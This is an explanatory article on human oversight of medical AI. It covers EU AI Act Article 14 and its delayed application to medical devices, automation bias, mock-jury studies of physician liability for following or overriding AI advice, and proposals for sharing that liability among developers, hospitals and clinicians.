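*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Developers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable users to remain aware of automation bias.

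Qazi and colleagues' first trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions how anyone would enforce a duty to enable that awareness. It also argues that the Act's focus on developers does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes staffing, such as a hospital giving each physician eight patients, which a developer can't change.

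Article 14 has a much stronger safeguard for AI systems that identify people remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions such as policing. The article does not require this for a diagnosis. That is probably right for urgent care, because a compulsory second check of every sepsis alert would often delay treatment, but a second check would be feasible for some slower decisions.

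None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Act separately lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so they could apply to some triage tools eight months before they apply to medical devices such as sepsis alerts.

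Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular duties where product rules already give equivalent protection. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission proposed a broader change in December 2025 that would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament because devices would still be labelled "high-risk" without the obligations that give the label meaning.

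On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee supported removing requirements duplicated across the AI Act and the device rules. It also asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices and wanted hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk ones, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament plans to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The committee's interest in hospitals is promising because hospitals control staffing, but a rule on oversight might not set aside time for it.

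The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. Its general device regulations cover software with a medical purpose, but the expectation that clinicians review the output comes largely from guidance, such as NHS England's advice on scribes. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing negligence claims, says most current frameworks, including its own, emphasise supervision, validation and final sign-off by a clinician.

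### The clinician as the final safeguard

Regulators have good reasons for wanting a clinician to review the output. Software that passes every test before sale can still be wrong about a particular patient. The legal scholar Nicholson Price writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that national bodies and hospitals can govern AI in part, but leave much of the work to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the setting. The EU also presents human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after developers have met the AI Act's other requirements.

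Clinician review also lets hospitals adopt new tools sooner, because regulators don't have to establish in advance that the software is safe without it. That benefits patients if the tool is good. The dispute is about how much protection the review provides and who is to blame when it fails.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is unreliable. They suggest designing systems that make it more effective rather than abandoning it. Telling clinicians to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem, because someone who agrees that checking matters can still miss a rare error.

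In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a specialist who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. They also say that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated. So although the FDA considers a sepsis alarm a device, a regulator may not have examined the one a hospital uses.

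Patil and colleagues (2025) focus on the physician's need to avoid both relying on wrong advice and ignoring right advice. They call the resulting burden "almost superhuman", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, and think hospitals should carry more of it. The phrase is a little strong for one output with an obvious source, but more apt for 40 outputs in a shift when the physician doesn't know which are wrong.

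According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *The Lancet* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn oversight into cursory approval. Few studies have measured how many wrong outputs clinicians approve on ordinary shifts, so there is not yet enough evidence to say that this happens often.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) instead questions the human check by arguing, as described earlier, that AI alone can do better than people using the same AI. It acknowledges that the tests behind this claim don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

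Davy van de Sande and colleagues offer a more practical standard. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians can oversee a tool only if they know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. The table applies these four conditions to the two main sets of rules.

| Condition | FDA's fourth criterion | EU Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
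| Knowledge | Plain-language account of the data, method and testing | Understanding of the system's abilities and limits |
| Time | No exemption for urgent tools, but nothing about workload | Nothing specific |
| Authority | Assumes that clinicians use their own judgement | Users can disregard or override the output |
| Ability to intervene | Nothing specific | Users can stop the system |

The gap in the second row is that FDA considers time pressure when a decision is urgent, but not when a physician has too many non-urgent decisions to make. A patient with mild abdominal pain may be able to wait an hour for a careful review, but the physician might not have two free minutes in that hour.

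### Liability for following or overriding a tool

Fear of a lawsuit is one of clinicians' private incentives to review a tool's advice, but it doesn't always favour independent judgement. In both the US and Germany, a patient who sues must generally prove that the physician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Whether the physician breached that duty depends on what a reasonably careful physician would have done. A patient could therefore sue a physician for following wrong advice or for overriding correct advice.

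Lawyers once expected that following an AI's recommendation of unusual treatment would be legally riskier than rejecting it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries, so the researchers recruited German physicians as well as laypeople.

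Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

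The table arranges the newer results by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI advice | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Overridden | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

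American participants deducted 0.42 points for overriding the AI, whichever dose the physician gave, and 0.29 points for giving the nonstandard dose. If the AI recommends standard care, a physician who overrides it loses both amounts. If it recommends nonstandard care, the physician loses 0.29 points for accepting the advice or 0.42 for rejecting it, which explains why Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two.

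The paper concludes that malpractice law needn't discourage physicians from using AI. This is reassuring for physicians who worry about following good but unusual advice, but less so for those who suspect the advice is wrong, because overriding it also carries a small penalty.

The penalty is small, however, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Participants rated one cancer case on a screen, without hearing lawyers or discussing it with other jurors. The analysis left out nearly half of the Americans who took part because they didn't finish or failed attention checks. Participants weren't told that the physician was busy, so the results don't show whether a jury would forgive a physician for missing an error on a crowded shift.

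In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both studies, draws on the first to advise physicians to accept the AI's recommendation when in doubt, but to use their own judgement if they strongly believe it is wrong. This may be sound legal advice, but it is a worrying rule for overloaded physicians because doubt is often the only sign that an output needs checking.

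#### When a radiologist misses what the AI saw

In a 2025 experiment, people were more likely to consider a radiologist legally culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced the effect. This makes sense, since ignoring a tool that gives many false alarms is less careless than ignoring one that is nearly always right.

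The same group's next experiment tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

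Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had breached their duty after one reading, compared with 53% after two. Penn State describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to find a breach after a single reading, but the increase is about 40% based on these percentages. The difference is still large, given that the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions and the second reading didn't help the patient.

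Reading each scan twice may well improve care, for the same reasons as tools that ask clinicians to decide first. But it takes more time, and this experiment measured blame, not accuracy. It's also unknown whether a second reading would protect the radiologist if the AI had missed the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026). If a hospital requires two readings without reducing the number of scans, its radiologists might be easier to defend but more overloaded.

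Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says disagreeing with AI is so legally risky that radiologists have an incentive not to do it. Patients then go through extra tests and anxiety to protect the radiologist from liability. An emergency physician who doubts a sepsis alert has a similar legal reason to give antibiotics anyway.

### Proposals to share liability

Patil and colleagues cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators. Courts in the UK and Ireland seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article that predates the current tools.

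Many proposals would give people other than the treating clinician more of the work of keeping AI safe. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to provide checklists, track which uses of AI turn out well and share the results with physicians. *The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight* (Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst, 2024) calls for developers and users to share the testing and certification of tools. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that a summit organised by the medical journal *JAMA* recommended involving developers, clinicians, regulators and patients throughout a tool's life.

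These are reasonable ways to share the work, but a hospital could adopt all of them and still leave the physician as the main defendant. Someone has to decide who pays damages when a developer's tool is wrong, the hospital has assigned the physician eight patients, and the physician signs without checking the tool's output.

One principle would be to hold each party liable for what it controls: the developer for how often the tool is wrong, the hospital for staffing, and the physician for how they use the time they have. Removing the physician's liability altogether would be a mistake, because it would remove a reason to check the tool's output when there is time.

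Hospital liability could change how much time physicians have to review a tool's outputs. In the earlier example with the weaker tool, reviewing all 40 outputs from a shift prevents an average of $2,400 of harm to patients and takes physician time worth $160. A hospital that had to pay for all of the harm would gain by funding the review, even though the physician had little incentive to do it.

But the hospital pays only if patients claim. If one uncaught error in 20 leads to a payment of $5,000, the hospital spends $160 to save an average of $120, so liability no longer gives it a financial reason to fund the review. Patients are unlikely to claim for an undiscovered error in a note. Shared liability would work much better alongside audits that find the errors, if hospitals tell the affected patients.

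Developers will face more liability in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by defective software will be able to seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient would still have to prove the defect, which may be difficult if the tool worked as advertised and its manufacturer instructed clinicians to verify every output.

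Price's proposals would limit that defence. In the short term, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some AI as an independent tool that can work without constant oversight by clinicians, including where few are available. A developer would then have to show that the tool was safe even if nobody checked each output. That standard would be demanding for a sepsis alert, but it better reflects how an overloaded physician may use one.
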